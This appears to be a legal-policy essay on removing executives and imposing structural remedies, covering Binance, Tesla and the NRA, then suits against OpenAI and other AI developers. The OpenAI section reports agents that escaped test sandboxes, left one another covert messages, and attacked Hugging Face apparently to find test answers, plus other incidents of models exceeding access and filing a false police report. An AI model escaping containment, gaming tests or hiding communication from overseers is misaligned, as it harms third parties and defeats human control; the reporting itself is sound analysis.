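Binance's plea agreement prohibited Zhao from "any present or future involvement in operating or managing" its business, according to the *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2023). The ban began when the court accepted the plea and ends three years after the appointment of a monitor. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, obtained a separate civil order that keeps him off the board and requires at least three independent directors and new audit and compliance committees. Binance had never before appointed a proper board, DL News reported.

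Zhao did not have to sell his shares. Protos' *New Binance CEO makes CZ’s ‘non-executive’ role more blatant* cites a Bloomberg estimate that he owns about 90% of Binance. An owner with that large a stake normally receives most of the company's profits and can outvote everyone else when choosing directors. Requiring some directors to be independent limits whom the owner can choose but does not remove the owner's power to choose them.

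One state regulator did restrict Zhao as an owner. Under a consent order described by the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance (2025), he may not apply for a licence to transmit money in Georgia, even as the ultimate owner of the applicant.

### Two monitors and the money that reached Iran

Two monitors began overseeing Binance in 2024. Frances McLeod, of the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance, reports to the Justice Department for a three-year term. Sharon Cohen Levin, a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, reports to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, for a five-year term. Levin can demand almost any document and question any employee about compliance. If Binance fails to comply with her monitorship, it could owe a further $150 million that the Treasury suspended in 2023. Two Democratic members of Congress noted this in a letter to the government and both monitors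 (Casten and Meeks, 2026).

In February 2026, newspapers reported that Binance's investigators had found more than $1 billion flowing through the exchange to wallets linked to Iran. The transfers ran from March 2024 to August 2025, according to Unchained, so they began after Zhao resigned. Binance had fired some of the investigators. It says the firings were unrelated to their findings and that it found no sanctions violations.

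The amount of money involved is also disputed. Press reports put the flows as high as $1.7 billion. Binance says about $126 million eventually reached Iran-linked wallets after passing through several others (Daodu, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, 2026). Even the lower figure would be serious for a company that had pleaded guilty to violating sanctions on Iran.

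The monitors may not have had the access they were promised. Casten and Meeks cited reports that Binance had blocked many of Levin's earlier requests for information. In spring 2026 a senior Treasury official wrote to remind Binance that it had to give the monitor data and records promptly. Binance replied that it was "committed to cooperating with the independent monitor", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026).

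In September 2025, the Justice Department was in talks with Binance about letting the department's own monitor go, Brownell reported in *Binance nears deal to drop U.S. oversight requirement following US$4.3B settlement* (2025). The following April, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Department whether it had discussed ending the monitorship early, whether Binance had obstructed the monitor and whether the monitor had reported any misconduct. Neither monitor had said anything in public, Weiss reported in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (2026).

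In September 2026 the press reported that federal prosecutors in Manhattan were investigating whether Binance had knowingly let Iran-linked money through. The prosecutors had already sued to seize $61 million they traced to Iranian oil sales, although Binance is not a defendant in that case. On 9 October Tysen Duva, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, confirmed that the department was also reviewing whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. Prosecutors have not charged Binance or its staff in this investigation, and may never do so.

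If they find violations before the Justice Department's monitorship expires in May 2027, they could seek to extend it or bring new charges. FinCEN's monitorship should last until 2029.

### The pardon and Zhao's influence

President Trump pardoned Zhao on 22 October 2025. The White House said the Biden administration had prosecuted him "in their war on cryptocurrency", as Fortune (2025) reported.

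Protos considers it unclear whether Zhao's ban on managing Binance survived his pardon. There is a good argument that it did, because the ban is a term of the company's plea agreement and Trump pardoned Zhao, not the company. The CFTC's order is civil, and a pardon normally covers only crimes. *Binance names cofounder Yi He as new co-CEO* (Roberts, 2025) still described Zhao as barred six weeks after the pardon. But the Justice Department would have to enforce the plea agreement, under the president who pardoned Zhao. Casten and Meeks also pointed to a conflict of interest, because Binance had helped create a digital currency for the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

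The ban in Georgia's order lasts for five years or until Zhao receives a pardon, whichever is later, so the pardon did not end it early.

Zhao's actual influence is hard to measure. His successor, Richard Teng, is a former financial regulator who has tightened compliance and won licences in several countries. In December 2025 Binance made Yi He joint chief executive alongside Teng. She co-founded the company, owns an estimated 10% of it and has children with Zhao. Asked about Zhao's influence, she has said that her personal and professional lives are separate. Her long record at Binance could plausibly explain the promotion.

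Zhao also still talks publicly about the business. At a conference at Trump's Florida resort in February 2026, he said "We want to do much more business in the US", according to Bloomberg's *Binance’s Zhao Touts US Growth Bid at Trump Family Crypto Bash* (2026). After a hack in October, he assured users they would get their money back, and Binance later promised to cover all losses. The writer Molly White questioned his role in this, according to The Dispute Index's *Binance hack* (2026). Zhao says he no longer manages the company.

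None of this proves that Zhao broke the ban. He may not need to break it to influence Binance, since managers have good reason to consider what a 90% owner wants, especially when he can return in about six months. Removing him gave Binance a more experienced compliance leader and a board, but if the reports about Iran are right, it did not fix the controls. The cause could be Zhao's continuing influence, or a problem that never depended on him alone.

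### Tesla: losing the chair but keeping the company

Elon Musk lost much less than Zhao. On 7 August 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, with "funding secured". Tesla's shares jumped, and on 27 September the SEC sued him for fraud, alleging that he had not agreed even the basic terms of a deal with any investor. It asked the court to bar him from running any public company.

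Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the next day, and the day after that Musk and the SEC settled. Under the settlement:

- Musk gave up the chair for at least three years but stayed on as chief executive and a director.
- Tesla added two independent directors.
- Tesla set up a committee of independent directors to oversee his public statements, and he had to get approval before posting anything that could matter to investors.
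- Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million.

Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, defended the deal partly by noting that a company's future can depend on particular people's skills. The fall in the share price suggests that investors agreed. A full bar could have hurt the shareholders the SEC was trying to protect, and an AI developer with a famous founder would make the same argument.

The settlement changed Tesla's board more than it changed Musk's power. His replacement as chair, Robyn Denholm, had been a Tesla director since 2014. One of the two new directors was Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, who had called Musk a close friend. In a 2024 decision about Musk's pay, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick called Denholm's approach to oversight "lackadaisical". She also found that Musk had controlled Tesla in the pay negotiations, although he owned about 22% of the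 shares. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed her order cancelling his pay.

### The contempt motion against Musk

On 19 February 2019 Musk posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. A few hours later he corrected himself, saying he had meant that Tesla would be producing cars at that annual rate by the end of the year and that he still expected it to deliver about 400,000. Nobody had approved the first post. The SEC asked Judge Alison Nathan to hold him in contempt and said he had not sought approval for a single post about Tesla since the policy began.

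Musk replied that the post did not need approval because it only repeated information Tesla had already published. The policy covered posts that "reasonably could contain" information important to investors, so Musk was the first to judge whether each post needed approval. Vague wording like this makes contempt hard to prove, as in Apple's dispute with Epic.

Nathan never decided whether Musk was in contempt, and he paid no further penalty. At a hearing in April she told both sides to be reasonable and gave them two weeks to negotiate. They agreed to replace the general standard with a list of topics, including production figures, sales forecasts and possible mergers, and a securities lawyer must approve his statements on those topics in advance.

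The motion therefore made the rule much clearer but did not ensure compliance. In May 2020 Musk posted that Tesla's share price was too high, and the shares fell by about 10%. The SEC told Tesla that he should have had the post approved, according to letters that the *Wall Street Journal* later obtained. Tesla answered that the post was only a personal opinion, and the SEC did not go back to court.

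Musk later tried to end the settlement, arguing that it restricted his free speech and that he had signed it under pressure. A trial judge refused in 2022, an appeals court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024. These rulings are a useful precedent for holding a founder to safety promises.

The SEC might have done worse at trial. In February 2023 a San Francisco jury cleared Musk in a suit by investors over the same 2018 posts. The investors had to prove some things that the SEC would not have had to prove, such as that the posts caused their losses, but the verdict shows that a bar on Musk was far from certain.

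### The National Rifle Association: removal without an owner

The National Rifle Association (NRA) is a gun-rights nonprofit, so nobody owns it. Wayne LaPierre had led it since 1991. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the NRA, LaPierre and three other current or former executives. She alleged that the executives had spent millions of dollars of the NRA's money on themselves and their friends, and asked the court to dissolve the organization.

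The NRA then filed for bankruptcy in Texas, where it hoped to reincorporate. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing in May 2021 because its real purpose was to escape the New York lawsuit.

Justice Joel Cohen, the New York trial judge, rejected the request for dissolution in March 2022. He called it the "corporate death penalty" and gave three main reasons:

- The alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the NRA, its members and its donors. Dissolution required harm to the public.
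- Milder remedies could deal with the misconduct, such as removing the executives and making them repay the money.
- Dissolving the NRA could interfere with its members' rights to speak and organise.

LaPierre announced his resignation in January 2024, days before the trial. In February a jury found that he had violated his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million, of which he had already repaid about $1 million. The jury also found that the NRA had mismanaged its assets and failed to protect whistleblowers.

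In July 2024, after a second trial, held without a jury, Cohen barred LaPierre from returning to the NRA's leadership for ten years. James had also asked for an independent monitor, but Cohen refused because he thought one would be disruptive and expensive "without corresponding benefits". He also worried about the government intruding on an organisation whose main activity is political speech. He told the two sides to work out narrower governance reforms.

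By then the NRA had new leaders. In May its board had chosen Doug Hamlin, whom LaPierre's critics supported, to run it. This made the case for a monitor weaker than if LaPierre's allies had still been in charge.

LaPierre's removal probably reduced his power more than Zhao's did, because LaPierre had no shares he could use to choose the board. Directors loyal to him could have stayed on the board, but they would have had to keep winning elections. Removing an executive from an AI developer controlled by a nonprofit could have a similar effect, although the executive may have other sources of power, such as the loyalty of researchers or investors. The free-speech argument against a monitor would be weaker for an AI developer than for the NRA, particularly if the monitor checked only testing and security.

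### The legal routes to removal

How hard it is to remove an executive depends on the type of organisation and who is asking.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal securities law | SEC | Securities fraud, and conduct that shows the person is unfit to serve | Any post as an officer or director of a public company |
| Settlement | Prosecutors or a regulator | Nothing, if the other side agrees | Whatever the settlement specifies |
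| New York nonprofit law | Attorney general, among others | Cause, such as a serious breach of duty | Their position at that organisation |
| Delaware corporation law | The company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf | An earlier felony conviction or judgment for disloyalty connected with the job, bad faith, and irreparable harm if the director stays | Their seat on that company's board |
| Federal banking law | Bank regulators | Misconduct, a resulting harm or personal gain, and dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety | Any role in the banking industry, unless regulators consent |

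Proving securities fraud is not enough to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Judges consider six factors that the federal appeals court in New York set out in *SEC v. Patel* (1995): how serious the fraud was, whether the person had done it before, what position they held, how deliberate it was, how much they stood to gain, and whether they are likely to do it again. Judges still consider these factors even though Congress lowered the standard from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness" in 2002.

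This route has two gaps for AI safety. An executive who ignored a safety law but told investors the truth about it would not have committed securities fraud. And the bar covers only public companies, so a barred executive could still run a private AI developer.

Under Delaware's route, someone must first win a conviction or judgment against a director, then bring a second case to remove them. It applies only to directors, so a chief executive could lose their board seat and keep their job. Nonprofit law fits some AI cases better because a breach of duty can be enough for removal, and Musk has asked a court to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI.

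Bank regulators have the strongest powers. They start the case within their own agency, and can suspend someone immediately if necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The person can appeal to a court. In 2020 John Stumpf, a former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's fake-accounts scandal. He had retired in 2016, so the ban came too late to change how Wells Fargo responded to the scandal.

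Bank regulators can remove an executive for disregarding a bank's safety, even if the executive was not dishonest. A similar rule for AI could cover an executive who openly and repeatedly overrode failed safety tests. No American AI regulator has this power.

### Do bars reduce repeat violations?

There is little direct evidence on whether barring executives works. A researcher would need to compare barred executives with similar ones who were not barred, but judges and regulators bar the worst offenders. A bar also removes the person's opportunity to repeat the offence in the same kind of job, so a low rate of repeat violations would not show that the bar had changed anyone's behaviour or deterred others.

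*The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, provides some indirect evidence. It followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2006, and found that 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement case. Most executives in that position would therefore leave anyway, so a bar mainly affects what they do next. Founders with voting control may be an exception, because nobody inside the company can dismiss them.

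Research on financial advisers supports barring people from a whole industry instead of one company. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half lost their jobs afterward, but many of those found another in the industry within a year. However, advisers deal with individual customers, and an executive's misconduct may depend more on the company than an adviser's does.

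### Closing the gap between office and ownership

A person can keep running a company without holding any office. Martin Shkreli went to prison in 2017 for securities fraud but remained the largest shareholder of the drug company he had founded. The judge who later banned him from the industry, in an unrelated case, found that he had kept influencing the company from prison, partly through a smuggled phone. Her ban therefore covers indirect participation as well as formal jobs.

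Banking law deals with this more directly. Someone under a federal banking ban who owns shares in a bank keeps the shares' financial value but may not vote for the bank's directors. If Binance's settlement had included a similar term, Zhao would still have received his share of the profits, but someone else would have chosen the board.

A settlement with an AI developer could do this by transferring a founder's votes to an independent trustee for the length of the ban. It could also require the court's approval before the founder's relatives or business partners took senior jobs. A judge would find it harder to impose these terms after a trial, because an ordinary officer and director bar does not cover a person's shares. The judge would need another source of legal authority, as well as evidence that the founder was likely to use the votes to evade the ban.

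Zhao's ban and the Justice Department's monitorship both last three years from the monitor's appointment, so the monitor is due to leave just as Zhao becomes free to return. Keeping the monitor for at least a year after a founder comes back would be safer. A state could also put the ban in its own civil order, which a president cannot cancel with a pardon.

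## The lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI developers

No court has yet ordered a structural remedy against a frontier AI developer. California and Delaware have come closest, through a pair of agreements in October 2025 in which OpenAI promised them that a committee of its nonprofit parent could stop the release of a model. Since then, Elon Musk has lost a lawsuit that sought to remove OpenAI's leaders, California has sued the company over a cyberattack by its models, and four nonprofits have asked a judge to stop five developers from building new models.

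### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up a business that it controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan.

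Under the revised plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Both attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists that state's conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar ones. The table shows the main conditions and their limits. Some of the limits come from *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan.

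| Subject | What OpenAI promised | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Only the foundation can appoint them, and it can remove them | Two-thirds of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | OpenAI has not published how it defines these decisions |
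| Releasing models | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own risk limits | The document that sets out the committee's authority is not public |
| Independence | The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other foundation director must stay off the company's board | All the other directors can sit on both boards |
| Later changes | The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission | California gets a warning but no veto |

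Only the two attorneys general can enforce these promises. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Under California's agreement, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

The California agreement is not a court order, so breaking it would not be contempt. OpenAI could be held in contempt only if the state sued, proved the breach and won an order, and OpenAI then disobeyed that order. The agreement sets no penalties and provides no monitor. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require notice. Facebook's 2019 privacy order, by contrast, required an outside assessor to test the company's controls.

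Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. There is now some evidence against this view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted.

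Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance, but found no public sign that the committee had any staff of its own. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had also not named the second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. The review's lead author, Tyler Whitmer, has since become a lawyer for the nonprofits suing OpenAI, so he is not neutral, but OpenAI could easily disprove either point if it were wrong.

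### Musk's attempt to remove OpenAI's leaders

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission in pursuit of profit. He wanted the court to remove both men and undo the change to a for-profit structure. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he also sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages.

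The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had held Apple in contempt a year earlier. She used an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind her. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day.

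The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), which drew on the verdict form. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

Musk will probably find it difficult to win an appeal. The date by which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The unusual use of an advisory jury could give Musk's lawyers an argument. But Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate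 Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal would have to focus on the judge's own conclusions.

The result is weak evidence of whether a court would remove an AI executive in a stronger case. Musk runs a competitor, and his complaints concerned decisions that went back years. In 2025 California's attorney general also refused to make him a relator, a private person who sues in the state's name, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). An attorney general who sued over a breach of the 2025 promises would have a much more recent claim and clear authority to bring it, as New York's did against the National Rifle Association.

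### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could hack. It ran them as agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps) inside sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

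Not For Private Gain compiled the sequence of events from OpenAI's technical report, outside investigations and the press:

- **May.** Agents found a way onto the internet. Agents in separate sandboxes also began leaving one another messages on an improvised board, which an OpenAI team noticed without understanding its importance.
- **27 June.** OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
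- **4–7 July.** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which erased the message board, and resumed the tests three days later. The agents soon found another way to communicate.
- **Mid-July.** About 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
- **21 July.** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It had not realised this until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

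OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The foundation's safety committee would have struggled to prevent this by halting a release, its best-known power, because the company was still testing the model. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June.

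### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

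The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an activity that unreasonably interferes with rights a whole community shares.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. Meanwhile, it assured the public that it tested models securely and watched them closely. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents,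 Xinhua reported.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer on one point, since a developer may have to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack in order to measure how well it can. But removing them makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important, and both failed.

OpenAI has responded publicly that California singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These other incidents might persuade a judge that the problem is hard, but they are not a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

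The two sides also disagree about the subpoena. Bonta says OpenAI has "thwarted" his investigation by sending mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. California can ask a judge to enforce such a subpoena, and now that it has sued, it can also demand documents and testimony in the case. That power may be one of the suit's most useful effects, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how serious the other incidents were.

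According to Xinhua, the state wants:

- an order to stop the alleged unlawful practices
- an order to abate, or put an end to, the public nuisance
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of any profits from the violations.

California's suit asks for a conduct remedy and money. No report of the suit mentions a request for a receiver, a monitor, a breakup or the removal of an executive.

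The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each misleading statement counted every time it reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted many thousands of separate communications as violations.

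California did not base its case on SB 53, possibly because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote its framework under that law mainly to cover models it has released to outsiders. A developer that writes its own safety duties can leave out the activity that later causes harm, a gap the older laws don't have.

### The nonprofits' suit

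Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. They are not asking for money.

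The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They list recent incidents as well. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and in another, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database. They argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and so should not build more powerful ones.

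The plaintiffs call practices such as developing AGI and having AI systems improve themselves unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had filed a response when that article appeared, the day after the suit was filed.

Matching the remedy to the violation is a much bigger problem in this suit than in California's. Amodei's estimate is good evidence that the industry takes catastrophic risk seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular model Anthropic plans to train would break the law. The incidents are stronger evidence of unlawful conduct, but a judge could respond to them by ordering better sandboxes and monitoring. To justify a freeze, the nonprofits would have to prove that nothing milder would work. They would also have to explain why stopping five companies would make the public safer if others,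 including Chinese developers, continued.

A freeze would also be hard to draft because developers constantly retrain and adjust their models, so the order would have to define when a changed model becomes a new one. Apple's dispute with Epic shows how much a company can exploit a gap in an injunction.

### What the Unfair Competition Law allows

Both November suits rely on California's unfair competition law, which allows remedies that go further than anything the plaintiffs are known to have requested. Section 17203 of the state's Business and Professions Code lets a judge make whatever orders "may be necessary to prevent" unfair competition, "including the appointment of a receiver". It is one of the few laws that clearly apply to a large AI developer and name a structural remedy.

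A request for a receiver would almost certainly fail now, because the appointment must be necessary and a judge could still try milder measures. OpenAI has not yet broken any court order in the case. The request would become more realistic if OpenAI lost, received a clear order to secure its tests, and then let agents escape again.

A California judge could impose only small fines on a developer that violated an injunction. Section 17207 sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an unfair competition injunction, or for each day if the violation continues, which is at most about $2.2 million a year for one continuing violation. State law also generally caps the fine for contempt at $1,000 per violation, whereas federal judges can impose daily fines large enough to hurt a company. A California judge can jail a person who refuses to do something the order requires until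 they do it. This might work on an executive, but it would be an extraordinary step. Because the fines are low, a state judge might turn to a receiver or a stricter injunction sooner than a federal judge would.

### Abating a nuisance: the lead paint case

Public nuisance law gives California another way to get more than an order to stop the harmful conduct. The best precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), in which ten Californian cities and counties made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes.

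ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, or their predecessors, had sold lead paint in the first half of the twentieth century. The paint was still on the walls of many old houses, and lead poisons children who swallow the dust or flakes. After a trial without a jury, a judge found the three companies liable and ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and making them safe under the court's supervision. The companies would get back any money left after four years.

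The appeals court explained that the fund was not an award of damages, because it paid only to prevent future harm, while damages compensate people for harm they have already suffered. To establish liability, the cities and counties had to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that this was hazardous, not merely that they had sold a dangerous product. The evidence of such promotion ended in 1950, so the court removed newer houses from the order. It told the trial judge to recalculate the fund and hold a hearing on a suitable receiver to run it.

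The recalculated fund was $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began.

A similar fund could pay for organisations to protect themselves from escaped agents. Bonta hints at this in his complaint when he argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost" of guarding against AI companies' unsafe experiments. But a fund suits lead paint better than AI testing, because the paint companies had stopped selling the product decades earlier and only the cleanup remained. OpenAI creates a new risk each time it tests a more capable model, so abatement would mostly mean changing how it runs those tests and having someone check that the changes last.

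### Do the plaintiffs have the right to sue?

Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property. This requirement is a problem for the nonprofits but not for California, because the attorney general can enforce the law without having suffered any harm.

The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as grounds to sue. The association's staff had spent time helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy, and the court required only that such work serve the group's existing mission and not be just preparation for a lawsuit. The nonprofits have a fair chance of meeting that test, but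 they may have to do so separately for each developer and each practice they want to stop.

### Does nuisance law cover AI testing?

Courts in several states have worried that public nuisance law could become a way to regulate any harmful product. Rhode Island's Supreme Court threw out a lead paint verdict in 2008 because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it hurt children. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 on similar grounds.

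Those decisions don't bind California, and the argument about control is weak here because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems, in a test that OpenAI had started and could have stopped. California can also use the events of late June and early July as evidence that OpenAI knew something was wrong, which is the kind of knowledge the *ConAgra* court required.

OpenAI has a better argument about who was harmed. A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the attack's known victims are a small number of organisations. California replies that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, but it will want evidence that serious harm is likely, not just possible. The details of the 80 incidents could settle this, which is another reason the argument over the subpoena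 matters.

### Free speech

Developers may argue that the First Amendment protects models and their output as speech. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit allowed an injunction against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did, not any message it expressed. An order to keep hacking agents inside a sandbox is even easier to defend on this reasoning, since breaking into a server is not speech.

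OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects its public statements about safety. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) gives California a strong precedent against this defense. Nike had defended its factories in press releases and letters, and the state's Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. California must still identify statements specific enough to be false, which might include a claim that OpenAI continuously monitored its tests but would not include a promise to take safety seriously.

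Free speech would be a more serious obstacle to the nonprofits' freeze. An order against releasing any new model would stop people from using even safe new models to write and find information. An order to publish safety information could raise a separate question about compelled speech. Courts are already considering a related dispute over a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A federal judge refused a request by xAI, Musk's AI company, to block the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

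### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the United States currently has no federal AI safety statute that these suits could conflict with. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws cannot cancel those laws by itself. That power belongs mainly to Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI regulation. The plaintiffs are also using general laws that apply to every business, which makes it harder to describe their suits as state AI regulation.

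The companies might add that one state's court should not set rules for a national industry. The US Supreme Court was unsympathetic to a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's rules on pork produced mostly in other states. California's position is stronger against OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco and promised in the 2025 agreement to keep its headquarters in the state.

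Preemption could become a much stronger defence if the new Congress passes an AI law. A federal law that set minimum standards might not affect these suits, but one that replaced state rules could end the suits or make an existing order unenforceable. An attorney general negotiating a settlement now would be wise to have OpenAI promise to keep following the terms even if federal law changes.

### Can a judge do this job?

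California courts can decline to hear an unfair competition case if the remedy would make the judge do an agency's work or settle a complicated policy question. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), for example, an appeals court agreed that a judge should not decide whether a chain of nursing homes had enough nurses, because the state health department already regulated staffing.

No agency does the equivalent job for frontier AI, so a judge who declined California's case would leave the question to OpenAI. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The judge could turn those statements into specific, dated requirements instead of inventing a standard, and have an expert check them. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that a judge could not understand measures it had already announced.

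The companies may also argue that the legislature addressed AI safety in SB 53 and chose small fines. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that judges cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that another statute clearly permits. But a statute that sets a modest fine for one kind of misconduct does not permit other kinds, and under Section 17205 the Unfair Competition Law's remedies add to those in other statutes unless the legislature expressly provides otherwise.

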